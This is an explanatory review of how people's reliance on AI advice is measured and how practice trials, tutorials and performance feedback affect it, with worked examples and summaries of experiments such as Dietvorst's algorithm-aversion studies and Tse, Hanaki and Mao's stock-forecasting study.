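# How user training and performance feedback shape reliance on AI advice in decision-making

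## What reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which a person's final decision follows an AI system's recommendation. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each read 40 X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI tool put a red triangle beside every finding it rated as at least 60% likely. When the tool marked a finding that the radiologist hadn't seen, the radiologist could add it or leave it out.

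Both the AI tool and radiologists make mistakes. Radiologists get the best results by accepting the tool's reading when it is right and keeping their own when the tool is wrong, but nothing on the screen shows when the tool is wrong. People can prepare for this problem beforehand through practice cases or instruction, and they can learn during the work from feedback on how their decisions turned out. Whether either method works depends on what counts as success, and therefore on how researchers measure reliance.

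### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe directly. Trust is a person's belief or stated attitude that the AI is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. A person can have one without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option, or who trusts the adviser in general but rejects one particular suggestion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

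In experiments, people's opinion of AI advice and their reliance on it do not always change together. When Schemmer's team added explanations to an AI's advice, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 39% of the time, compared with 30% without explanations, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, yet relied on it just as much. A questionnaire showing that training raised trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance.

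Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are errors in single cases, so the same person can make both in one session. Schoeffer's team instead applies the terms to a person's overall rate, so that someone over-relies by following a larger share of the advice than the share that is right. On that definition, a user who follows 70% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time does neither, even if they follow many of the wrong recommendations. The case-by-case definition still counts those errors as over-reliance.

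### The usual experiment and its alternatives

In most experiments, the participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and they used it to study human advice long before they applied it to AI. For example, in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about that person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and, as an attention check, had to identify the features it highlighted. Afterward, they made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which recorded a first answer before showing the AI's advice.

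Asking for a first answer lets a researcher see whether the advice changed it, but it also changes behaviour. Fogliato and colleagues showed some radiologists the AI's reading together with the X-ray, and had the others record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the reading. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their diagnosis. The study had only 19 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the usual experiment, which asks for a first answer, may understate how much people follow advice in workplaces that show it from the start.

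Showing the advice from the start is closer to how many people work, but it makes reliance harder to measure. A user who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed the advice or may have reached that answer without it. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, partly solved this problem. Their participants sorted blurred photographs into 16 categories, alternating between blocks with AI help and blocks without. A statistical model used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's skill and each photograph's difficulty. It could then estimate what the person would probably have answered alone and how often the AI's answer had replaced their own. These estimates closely tracked the switching in a separate group who gave an answer before seeing the advice.

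Some systems show advice only when the user asks for it, so reliance includes the decision to ask. A user whose answers seldom match the AI's may have rejected its advice or never asked to see it, and researchers can't tell which unless they count requests separately.

In other experiments, the AI's answer replaces the user's own. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, told participants that they would estimate where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus payment. Given a choice between a statistical model's estimate and their own, 66% chose the model's, and 88% chose it over another participant's. Reliance here means delegating the estimate before seeing the AI's recommendation, so it reflects a general opinion of the AI and cannot show whether someone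 would have spotted a bad recommendation.

None of these designs fits chatbot conversations well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, or absorb its framing of a problem over many turns without receiving advice at any single moment. Personal and moral questions make excessive reliance harder to identify because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes, they may have no correct answer.

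### Numerical estimates: weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which some papers call the shift rate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a user first estimates 100, receives advice of 120 and settles on 105. The user has moved 5 of the 20 units towards the advice, so the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it completely. A user who moves away from the advice, to 95, gets −0.25, and one who overshoots to 130 gets 1.5. Logg and colleagues follow the common practice of counting negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are very close, a small change in the final estimate can change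 the weight a lot.

The best weight depends on the adviser. For advice from one randomly chosen person, it is usually 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates, but people typically give about 0.3. In one of Logg's experiments, participants gave a weight of 0.34 to an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates, although the researchers put the ideal weight at 1.

Weight of advice measures how far people move towards advice but not whether they were wise to move, a limit that matters whenever it is used to study training. In another of Logg's experiments, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and all received the advice "163 pounds". He weighed 164, so giving the advice more weight made people more accurate. Had the advice been 220, giving it the same weight would have been a worse decision. To assess judgement using weight of advice, researchers have to give participants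 both good and bad advice and report the results for each separately.

### Yes-or-no decisions: 100 cases

When a decision has two possible answers, the user either follows the AI's advice or does not, so researchers can measure reliance by counting how often the user follows it. For example, an AI might give 70 right recommendations and 30 wrong ones. A user who follows 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones under-relies in 10 of 70 cases (14%) and over-relies in 20 of 30 (67%).

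The level of reliance is how often the user follows the advice overall, here 80 times in 100. Discrimination is how much more often the user follows right advice than wrong advice, here 19 percentage points (86% minus 67%). The user makes 70 correct decisions, 60 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice, which is the same total they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

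Now suppose that a warning about AI errors makes this user more sceptical of all the AI's recommendations. The user follows 39 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has dropped from 67% to 37%, and a study that reported only that figure would make the warning look successful. But under-reliance has risen from 14% to 44%, and correct decisions have fallen from 70 to 58. Discrimination is still 19 points, so the warning lowered the user's reliance without changing how well they distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

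Another user, who has learned something about where the AI fails, follows 68 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. This user's reliance level is also 80%, but discrimination is three times as high, at 57 points, and 86 decisions are correct.

| | Original user | After the general warning | After learning where the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 60 | 39 | 68 |
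| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Level of reliance | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 19 | 19 | 57 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 58 | 86 |

Schoeffer and colleagues similarly distinguish the quantity of reliance from its quality, and calculate how each affects accuracy. If an AI is right with probability *p*, a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows a share *L* of it will on average be correct in a share (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*L* of cases. When *p* and *L* are both 0.7, accuracy is 58%. By the same arithmetic, a user with discrimination *D* gains a further 2*p*(1 − *p*)*D*. With *p* at 0.7, accuracy is therefore 0.30 + 0.40*L* + 0.42*D*.

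The formula shows why a rise in accuracy is ambiguous. With this AI, ten more points of reliance raise accuracy about as much as ten more points of discrimination. An intervention that only persuades people to accept more advice can therefore look like an improvement in judgement, until their accuracy reaches the AI's. Exceeding the AI's accuracy takes discrimination or luck, and luck is a real possibility in short experiments. Schoeffer's team calculates that a user who follows 7 of 10 recommendations at random, when 7 of the 10 are right, has an 18% chance of beating the AI.

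Real users can show almost no discrimination between right and wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues recalculated the results of an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. The recalculated figures imply that participants who saw fixed explanations followed about 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones.

### What the first answer adds

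Those counts include every match with the AI as reliance, even when the user already had the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues object that this hides the effect of the advice. They argue that it matters whether the advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or only confirmed a mistake. Their measure excludes every case in which the user's first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which adopts the measure, explains that reliance cannot be inferred in those cases.

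The first of the two remaining ratios, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, among those where the user was initially wrong and the AI was right. The second, relative self-reliance, is the share in which the user kept their own answer, among cases where the user was initially right and the AI was wrong. Both ratios equal 1 when reliance is perfect.

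Suppose that the original user from the 100 cases gave first answers that already matched 50 of the AI's right recommendations and 12 of its wrong ones, and kept all of those answers. That leaves 20 cases in which the AI could have corrected the user. The user switched in 10 of them, so relative AI reliance is 50%. In the other 18 cases, the AI could have misled the user, and it did so in 8. Relative self-reliance is therefore 10 of 18, or 56%, and over-reliance is 44%, compared with 67% by the simple count. The gap between following right and wrong advice shrinks from 19 points to about 6, because much of the apparent discrimination came from what the user already knew about the task.

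In Schemmer's own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means that when participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like stubbornness. With explanations, the gap widened to 39% and 31%, although the rise in switching to right advice was only just statistically significant.

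Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies used the simple count, ten used Schemmer's approach and two used a third scheme, which classifies cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. A case in which the user's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong counts as over-reliance under the simple count but is left out of Schemmer's measure. Over-reliance rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing which cases are in the denominator. (The formulas in the review's appendix also need checking, because the one for weight of advice has its numerator and denominator swapped.) The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people, so the results provide little evidence about experts.

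### Training before the task, feedback during it

People can learn, before or during the real task, how much to rely on an AI. In practice trials before the task, they make decisions and see the results, which may show their own accuracy, the AI's or both. A tutorial instead explains the task, the AI or the errors the AI tends to make, sometimes with worked examples. Many experiments include a little training without studying its effect. For example, Schemmer's participants had two practice reviews with feedback and then 16 reviews without it, and Fogliato's radiologists had to pass a ten-question test on the task and the tool before they started.

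During the task, live feedback tells people whether their decisions, the AI's advice or both were right. It comes in several forms:

- Outcome feedback gives the correct answer for a single case, for example that the dog did have the finding.
- Summary feedback gives a score over a block of cases, such as 14 right out of 20.
- Comparative feedback puts the user's score beside the AI's, or beside the score that following the AI throughout would have earned: 14 for the user, say, and 16 for the AI.

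A user who scores 14 against the AI's 16 has a reason to follow the AI more often, but cannot tell from the scores in which cases to do so. Outcome feedback reveals individual errors, but only one case at a time, so the user has to work out what the errors have in common.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Seeing an AI's record can also make people less willing to rely on it. Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgement over a better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues reported this pattern in 2015. Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they named algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In the photograph experiment, with 202 participants, the weight was 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labelled as other people's.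 Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction showed the same preference. On average, the 119 academics whom the researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected aversion.

The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, as in the bonus experiment. Seventy US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the lay participants did, gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people.

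The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg's participants had no information about how the algorithm had performed, while the aversion that Dietvorst's team reported appeared after people had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Practice trials and live feedback also show users the AI's mistakes, so either could make them rely less on an AI that performs better than they do.

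## What users can learn from practice and from feedback

An ideal user takes the AI's advice when the AI is more likely than they are to be right in that kind of case, and otherwise keeps their own answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes good reliance in much the same way. To follow this rule, a user has to know how accurate they and the AI are, and where each fails.

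Suppose a vet has to decide whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a particular finding. Half the images are clear and half are blurred. The vet is right 60% of the time on both kinds. The AI is right on 90% of the clear images and 50% of the blurred ones, or 70% overall. Within each kind, their errors are independent.

The vet gets 600 images right working alone, 700 by accepting every AI recommendation, and 750 by following the AI on clear images and keeping their own answer on blurred ones. A vet who knew only the first two scores would sensibly accept every recommendation. To get from 700 to 750, the vet also has to know that the AI does badly on blurred images.

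### What each method can reveal

Practice, tutorials and feedback differ in how much of this they can supply.

| | User's own accuracy | AI's accuracy | Where each fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice trials showing only the user's results | Yes | No | The user's errors only |
| Practice trials showing both sets of results | Yes | Yes | Slowly, one case at a time |
| Tutorial about the AI | No | If it states a figure | The AI's errors, if it describes them |
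| Outcome feedback | If the user gave an answer | If the user saw the advice | Slowly, one case at a time |
| Summary feedback on final decisions | Mixed with the AI's | No | No |
| Comparative feedback | If it scores unaided answers | Yes | Only if it scores each kind of case separately |

Summary feedback is less useful than it looks. A vet who follows most of the AI's advice and scores 14 out of 20 learns how well they do with its help, but learns little about how well they would do without it.

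Outcome feedback can also be incomplete. In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), participants either answered a question themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and, if they had given one, their own. Someone who always delegated could therefore learn how often the AI was right, but not whether they would have done better themselves.

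### How little a short practice stage tells

Many experiments give participants ten practice trials or fewer. The AI in the example above is 10 percentage points more accurate than the vet, but after ten trials there is about a 40% chance that it has tied with the vet or done worse (17% for a tie and 24% for a loss). A vet who trusted the practice scores would often conclude that the AI was less accurate, or be unable to tell which of them was better.

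The chance that the AI ties or loses falls slowly as the number of trials grows. Over *n* trials, the AI leads by 0.1*n* on average, and the standard deviation of the lead is the square root of 0.45*n*. By the normal approximation, the chance that it ties or loses is about 31% after 20 trials. After 100 trials, the average lead is 10 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so the chance is still about 8%.

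Practice teaches so little partly because most trials don't help show whether the vet or the AI is more accurate. When both are right or both are wrong, the gap between their scores stays the same. They disagree on 46% of images, so on average fewer than five of every ten trials can change that gap.

Learning where the AI and the vet each fail takes even longer. If the ten trials contain five clear and five blurred images, the AI scores higher on the clear ones in 79% of practice sessions, but the vet scores higher on the blurred ones in only 50%. Both happen in about 40% of sessions. With 50 images of each kind, both happen in about 82%. This assumes that the vet already knows to watch for blur. Someone who has to discover that would need more trials, or a tutorial that pointed it out.

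### How beliefs about the AI change

A standard way to model this learning is to treat a user's starting belief as if it came from trials they had already seen. If the belief is *b* and it carries as much weight as *S* earlier trials, then after *n* new trials in which the AI is right *c* times:

new belief = (*S* × *b* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*)

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. A large *S* means that the user holds the belief firmly and new results move it slowly.

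A tutorial can set both *b* and *S*. Suppose a tutorial dwells on the AI's mistakes, so the vet comes to believe that the AI is right half the time. The vet, who knows their own accuracy is 60%, will prefer their own judgement until they believe the AI is right more than 60% of the time. If the AI is right in 70% of trials, its true rate, this takes just over *S* trials, which is about 10 if the tutorial made a mild impression and about 50 if it made a strong one.

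A firm belief is useful when it is correct. Suppose a tutorial has correctly taught vets that the AI is right 70% of the time, and the AI then gets only 4 of the next 10 images right by bad luck. A vet with an *S* of 10 lowers their estimate to 55% and stops relying on the AI. A vet with an *S* of 50 lowers it only to 65% and keeps relying on the AI, which is the better decision.

Biswas's team tested how closely people follow this model. Their 240 participants completed ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, with the AI's accuracy fixed at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. To estimate *S*, the researchers asked them beforehand what they would believe after one correct answer from the AI, and after one wrong answer. In the model, the gap between those two beliefs is 1/(*S* + 1), so someone who would move from 80% to 82% after a correct answer,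 or to 72% after a wrong one, has an *S* of 9.

Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction after feedback, but only about half as far as their own stated *S* implied. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Ending a task with a belief 10 points higher predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next one, although the AI's accuracy on grammar was unrelated to its accuracy at planning a trip. Practice on one kind of work may therefore distort reliance on another when the same AI does both.

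Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67% of belief reports didn't change after feedback, so "half as far" doesn't describe what most people did on most trials. The reports that did change moved about 95% as far as the model prescribed. That figure excludes every case of no movement, so it doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners. The unchanged reports don't prove that people learned nothing either, since some may have shifted their belief by a point or two and not bothered to move the slider.

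Telling people how accurate an AI is may not change how they use its advice either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and to revise their estimate after an AI recommendation. About half were told the AI's overall accuracy and how often it recommended each answer for people over and under 21. Both groups revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident view, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident view. Under Bayes' rule, advice of a fixed quality should change people's estimates most when they are unsure.

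### Giving the AI's errors extra weight

People often lose more trust after an AI's failure than they gain after a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with an automated pump for 60 trials. Their trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after it failed on trials 26 and 40.

A sharp drop in confidence after an AI fails can be justified. In the beta-binomial model, someone who believes an AI is right 90% of the time, with an *S* of 9, rises to 91% after a success and falls to 81% after a failure. A good AI rarely fails, so a failure is more informative than a success. Users overreact when they treat a failure as more than one trial's worth of evidence.

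Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that allows for this. Each success adds a weight *w*<sub>s</sub> to the evidence in the AI's favour, and each failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to the evidence against it. If the AI is right at a constant rate *r*, trust eventually settles at:

*r* *w*<sub>s</sub> / (*r* *w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*) *w*<sub>f</sub>)

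Trust settles at the AI's true accuracy if successes and failures count equally, but if failures count double, trust in an AI that is right 70% of the time settles at 54%. The vet, who is right 60% of the time, would then permanently prefer their own judgement to that of a better AI, and more practice would only make them surer. This happens whenever failures count more than about 1.6 times as much as successes, provided the vet judges their own record fairly.

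Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings from 39 people who supervised simulated drones. They report that failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did, but they measured trust rather than reliance.

According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), two earlier studies found that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more when it fails on an easy task than on a hard one. This makes sense if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. If they aren't, an error on a task people find easy may be a poor guide to the AI's accuracy on other tasks.

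Steyvers and Kumar suggest that some apparent aversion to algorithms comes from not knowing how one's own performance compares with the algorithm's. The participants in Dietvorst's experiments, who had seen the algorithm err, chose only once whether to use it and never learned how that choice turned out. They may have correctly lowered their opinion of the algorithm without realising that they would do even worse themselves. Steyvers and Kumar argue that people who make many reliance decisions and see the consequences better understand when to rely on the AI.

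The evidence is mixed on how well people learn when to rely on an AI. Tejeda and colleagues found that people classifying blurred photographs adjusted their reliance on the AI to their own confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and its overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible policy. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. The results probably differ partly because Tejeda's participants could see the AI's confidence in every case, so they had less need to work out for themselves where it failed.

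### Counting the same evidence twice

A person has good reason to become more confident when an AI reaches the same answer, but only if the two relied on different evidence. Treating the AI's answer as independent when it rests on the same evidence as one's own is called correlation neglect.

If the vet and the AI make independent errors on the vet's 1,000 X-rays, they agree on 540 images and are right on 420 of them, or 78%. If the same shadows mislead them both, so the vet misreads every image the AI misreads, their separate scores are still 60% and 70%, but they agree on 900 images and are right on only 600 of them, or 67%. A vet who assumed independence would then be too confident whenever the two agreed. Comparative feedback would not correct this, because the two overall scores are the same in both cases. The vet would have to see how often the answers they agreed on were right.

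Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when AI advice harms users who ignore how much of the AI's information they already have. In their model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues and average them to estimate a number. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. An ideal user allows for the overlap and never does worse with the AI than without it, but a user who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice and can do worse.

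If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, even this user always gains from the advice. Above one half, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and the advice helps only once the AI's precision (a measure of how closely its estimates cluster around the truth) exceeds (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1), where λ is the share of the AI's clues the person already has, τ<sub>H</sub> is the precision of the person's own evidence, and τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what they knew before seeing the case. If τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> both equal 1 and λ is 0.67, the AI needs a precision of 0.68 before it helps. Above about 1.10, the AI alone does better than the person using it, so the two are best together only in the narrow range between those values. Amin's team proposes training as one way to widen that range, but the paper is theoretical and does not test any training.

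*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet on average its predictions didn't improve their assessments. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. The paper shows that the first mistake alone would only reduce the benefit of the advice, whereas the second can make advice harmful in some cases. This is consistent with the results, since the radiologists did worse with the AI's predictions when the AI was uncertain. Teaching them only to trust the AI more would not correct the second mistake.

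### Two ways to lose accuracy

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the performance lost by relying too much or too little from the performance lost by failing to tell cases apart. They define a user's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the user's own. Like Schoeffer's team, they judge over-reliance and under-reliance by the overall level, but they compare it with an ideal user's.

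The framework compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the human alone.
- The benchmark is what an ideal user would score by choosing the better answer case by case, given all the information available.
- The constrained benchmark is what an ideal user would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did, but could choose the best cases in which to do it.
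- The last is the real user's own score.

Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the real score. Guo's team divides both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the full gain an ideal user could get from combining human judgment with AI advice.

For the vet, the baseline is 700 and the benchmark is 750. The table gives the losses as numbers of correct answers, before that division.

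| | Share of disagreements in which the vet follows the AI | Correct (of 1,000) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal vet | 46% | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in half of the disagreements on clear images, never on blurred ones | 23% | 675 | 75 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in three quarters of disagreements, chosen at random | 75% | 675 | 27 | 48 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 700 | 50 | 0 |

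The two vets who score 675 need different help. One already knows when the AI is better but doesn't follow it often enough, and comparative feedback on the clear images could fix that. The other has to learn that the AI performs poorly on blurred images, either from a tutorial about its errors or from outcome feedback on enough cases to reveal the pattern.

The last row shows a limitation of the measure. A vet who accepts all advice has no discrimination loss, because they never reject advice in the wrong cases, even though they aren't distinguishing good advice from bad. Discrimination loss can therefore fall simply because people follow the AI more.

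This may help explain a result from Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments. In a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words. Guo's team suggests that the accuracy figure helped them tell cases apart, but the figure was the same for every review, and the people who saw it also accepted the most advice. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it, so the experiment is a poor test of discrimination.

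Their reanalysis of a 2021 experiment with law school admission questions is more informative, because the AI there was about as accurate as the participants. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo's team found that the overall level of reliance accounted for very little of the gap between participants and an ideal user, and that most of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Their main estimate probably exaggerates the gap, since it assumes the ideal user knows how these particular questions turned out, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

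### What the experiments can test

If this account is right, luck should heavily influence whether a short practice stage raises or lowers people's reliance on the AI. Participants who happen to see the AI fail during practice should rely on it less afterwards than those who see the same AI succeed. Longer practice should narrow that difference.

Feedback that compares users' accuracy with the AI's should move them towards relying on whichever is more accurate. It should do little to help them tell right advice from wrong unless it gives separate scores for different kinds of case. Tutorials about the AI's errors should help users make this distinction, provided that they can recognise the error-prone cases. A tutorial that only warns that the AI makes mistakes should lower reliance on right and wrong advice alike.

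A persuasive tutorial given before feedback should make people slower to learn from that feedback, which helps if the tutorial was accurate and hurts if it wasn't.

The two departures from the ideal lead to different predictions. If people give AI errors too much weight, showing them more of the AI's record won't restore their reliance on a better AI, but showing them their own errors alongside it might. If people ignore shared evidence, they should be most overconfident when they and the AI agree, and should improve only with feedback that includes those cases.

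## Practice trials before the task

In the best-known experiments on practice trials, practice drove people away from a statistical model that was more accurate than they were.

### Watching a better model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants read about real past students (their test scores, essay quality and work experience, for example) and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. The researchers told them that a statistical model could make the same predictions from the same information, and assigned them at random to one of four first stages:

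- The control group had no practice.
- The human group made 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one.
- The model group made no predictions, but saw the model's prediction and the true result for 15 students.
- The model-and-human group made 15 predictions and saw their own prediction, the model's and the true result each time.

Everyone then made ten predictions. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted prediction that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

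People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Seeing only their own predictions made no significant difference, even though these had larger errors than the model's. Dietvorst's team found the same pattern in three more studies. In two of them, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, making ten practice predictions and then one paid prediction. The third repeated the admissions task, but participants chose between the model's predictions and those of an earlier participant.

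The table shows how much less often people who had seen both records chose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform. The differences are derived from the paper's chi-squared statistics and are the largest those statistics allow, so the true ones may be slightly smaller.

| Study | Participants | The model's rival | How much larger the human error was | Drop among all who saw both records | Drop among those who saw the model win |
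|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (admissions) | 361 | The participant | 15% | 41 points | 33 points |
| 3a (airlines) | 410 | The participant | 97% | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| 3b (airlines) | 1,036 | The participant | 90% | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 (admissions) | 354 | Another person | 15% | 24 points | 17 points |

In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both records, and the aversion persisted under three different payment rules.

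Because practice was short, chance affected which forecaster performed better in it. In Study 1, the model was the better forecaster overall, but 29 of the 90 people who saw both records did not see it do better. Excluding such people makes the drop in reliance on the model smaller in every study, so their reliance must have fallen more than other people's. Even without them, most of the drop remains.

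In Study 1, most people who had seen the model perform chose the human over it, even though those who had seen both records thought the model was more accurate. That group guessed that 37% of the model's predictions would come within 5 percentiles of the truth, against 32% of their own, and the true gap was about 4 points. People with no practice guessed 47% for the model. The bonuses imply that the model's true figure was about 18%, so practice had made people more realistic. The researchers collected these guesses after the choice, so they may differ from what people believed when they chose.

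In Study 3b, people who had seen both records overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was about 4.4. They correctly put their own at 8.3, so on average they still knew that the model was better. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people don't realise how badly they would do themselves. That may fit the participants who saw only the model's record, but it doesn't fit those who saw both.

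Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. After practice, people in Study 1 were about equally confident in the model and in themselves. Across the studies, most people who were about equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

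Another possible reason is that people expected to improve. Participants in Study 2 rated themselves well above the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. Such improvement could have justified relying on their own judgment, but their average error fell only slightly, from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 in the paid round.

### What a single choice leaves out

In this design, a participant who wanted to use the model for four students in ten would make the same choice as one who never wanted to use it. If many participants were nearly undecided, a slight loss of confidence could have changed their choices. The drops in the table therefore don't show how far anyone's opinion of the model fell.

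Participants also couldn't follow the model for some students and overrule it for others, so the experiments measure how much people relied on the model but not whether they relied on it for the right students. Participants had no chance to learn from their choice either, although a wrong choice in Study 1 cost them little, since the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own predictions $1.38.

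The model was better than the participants in every study, so any fall in reliance counted as a mistake. Researchers also have to test a bad model to find out whether practice puts people off algorithms in general or helps them judge which ones to use.

### Practice with a good and a bad algorithm

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, tested practice trials with 288 students at Osaka University. Each student saw a graph of an unnamed company's share price over 12 months and predicted the price 30 days later. Half of the students had a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, and half had a bad one, with an average of 18.4%. The researchers told every student their algorithm's average error.

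One third of the students in each half had no practice. Another third made forecasts for ten stocks and then saw their own errors. The rest did the same and also saw the algorithm's forecasts and errors for those stocks.

In the main task, students made a first forecast for each of 20 stocks and later saw the algorithm's forecast. For ten stocks they had to submit one of the two forecasts, and for the other ten they could submit any number. They received no feedback on these forecasts, and one randomly chosen stock determined their bonus.

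The table gives the average weight of advice. When students had to pick one of two forecasts, the weight for each stock was 0 or 1, so an average of 0.624 means they picked the algorithm's forecast about 62% of the time.

| Algorithm | Practice | Picking one of the two forecasts | Adjusting freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | 0.624 | 0.515 |
| Good | Own record | 0.481 | 0.435 |
| Good | Both records | 0.552 | 0.482 |
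| Bad | None | 0.476 | 0.469 |
| Bad | Own record | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Bad | Both records | 0.277 | 0.168 |

Without practice, the accuracy figure had little effect. Students who could adjust freely moved about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast whether its average error was 4.9% or 18.4%. Someone who has never forecast a share price doesn't know whether an error of 18% is bad.

Students who practised found that their average error was about 8%. Those with the bad algorithm then relied on it less than half as much, which was sensible. Those with the good algorithm also relied on it less, although they had just learned that it forecast better than they did. That drop was significant when they had to pick a forecast, but not when they could adjust freely.

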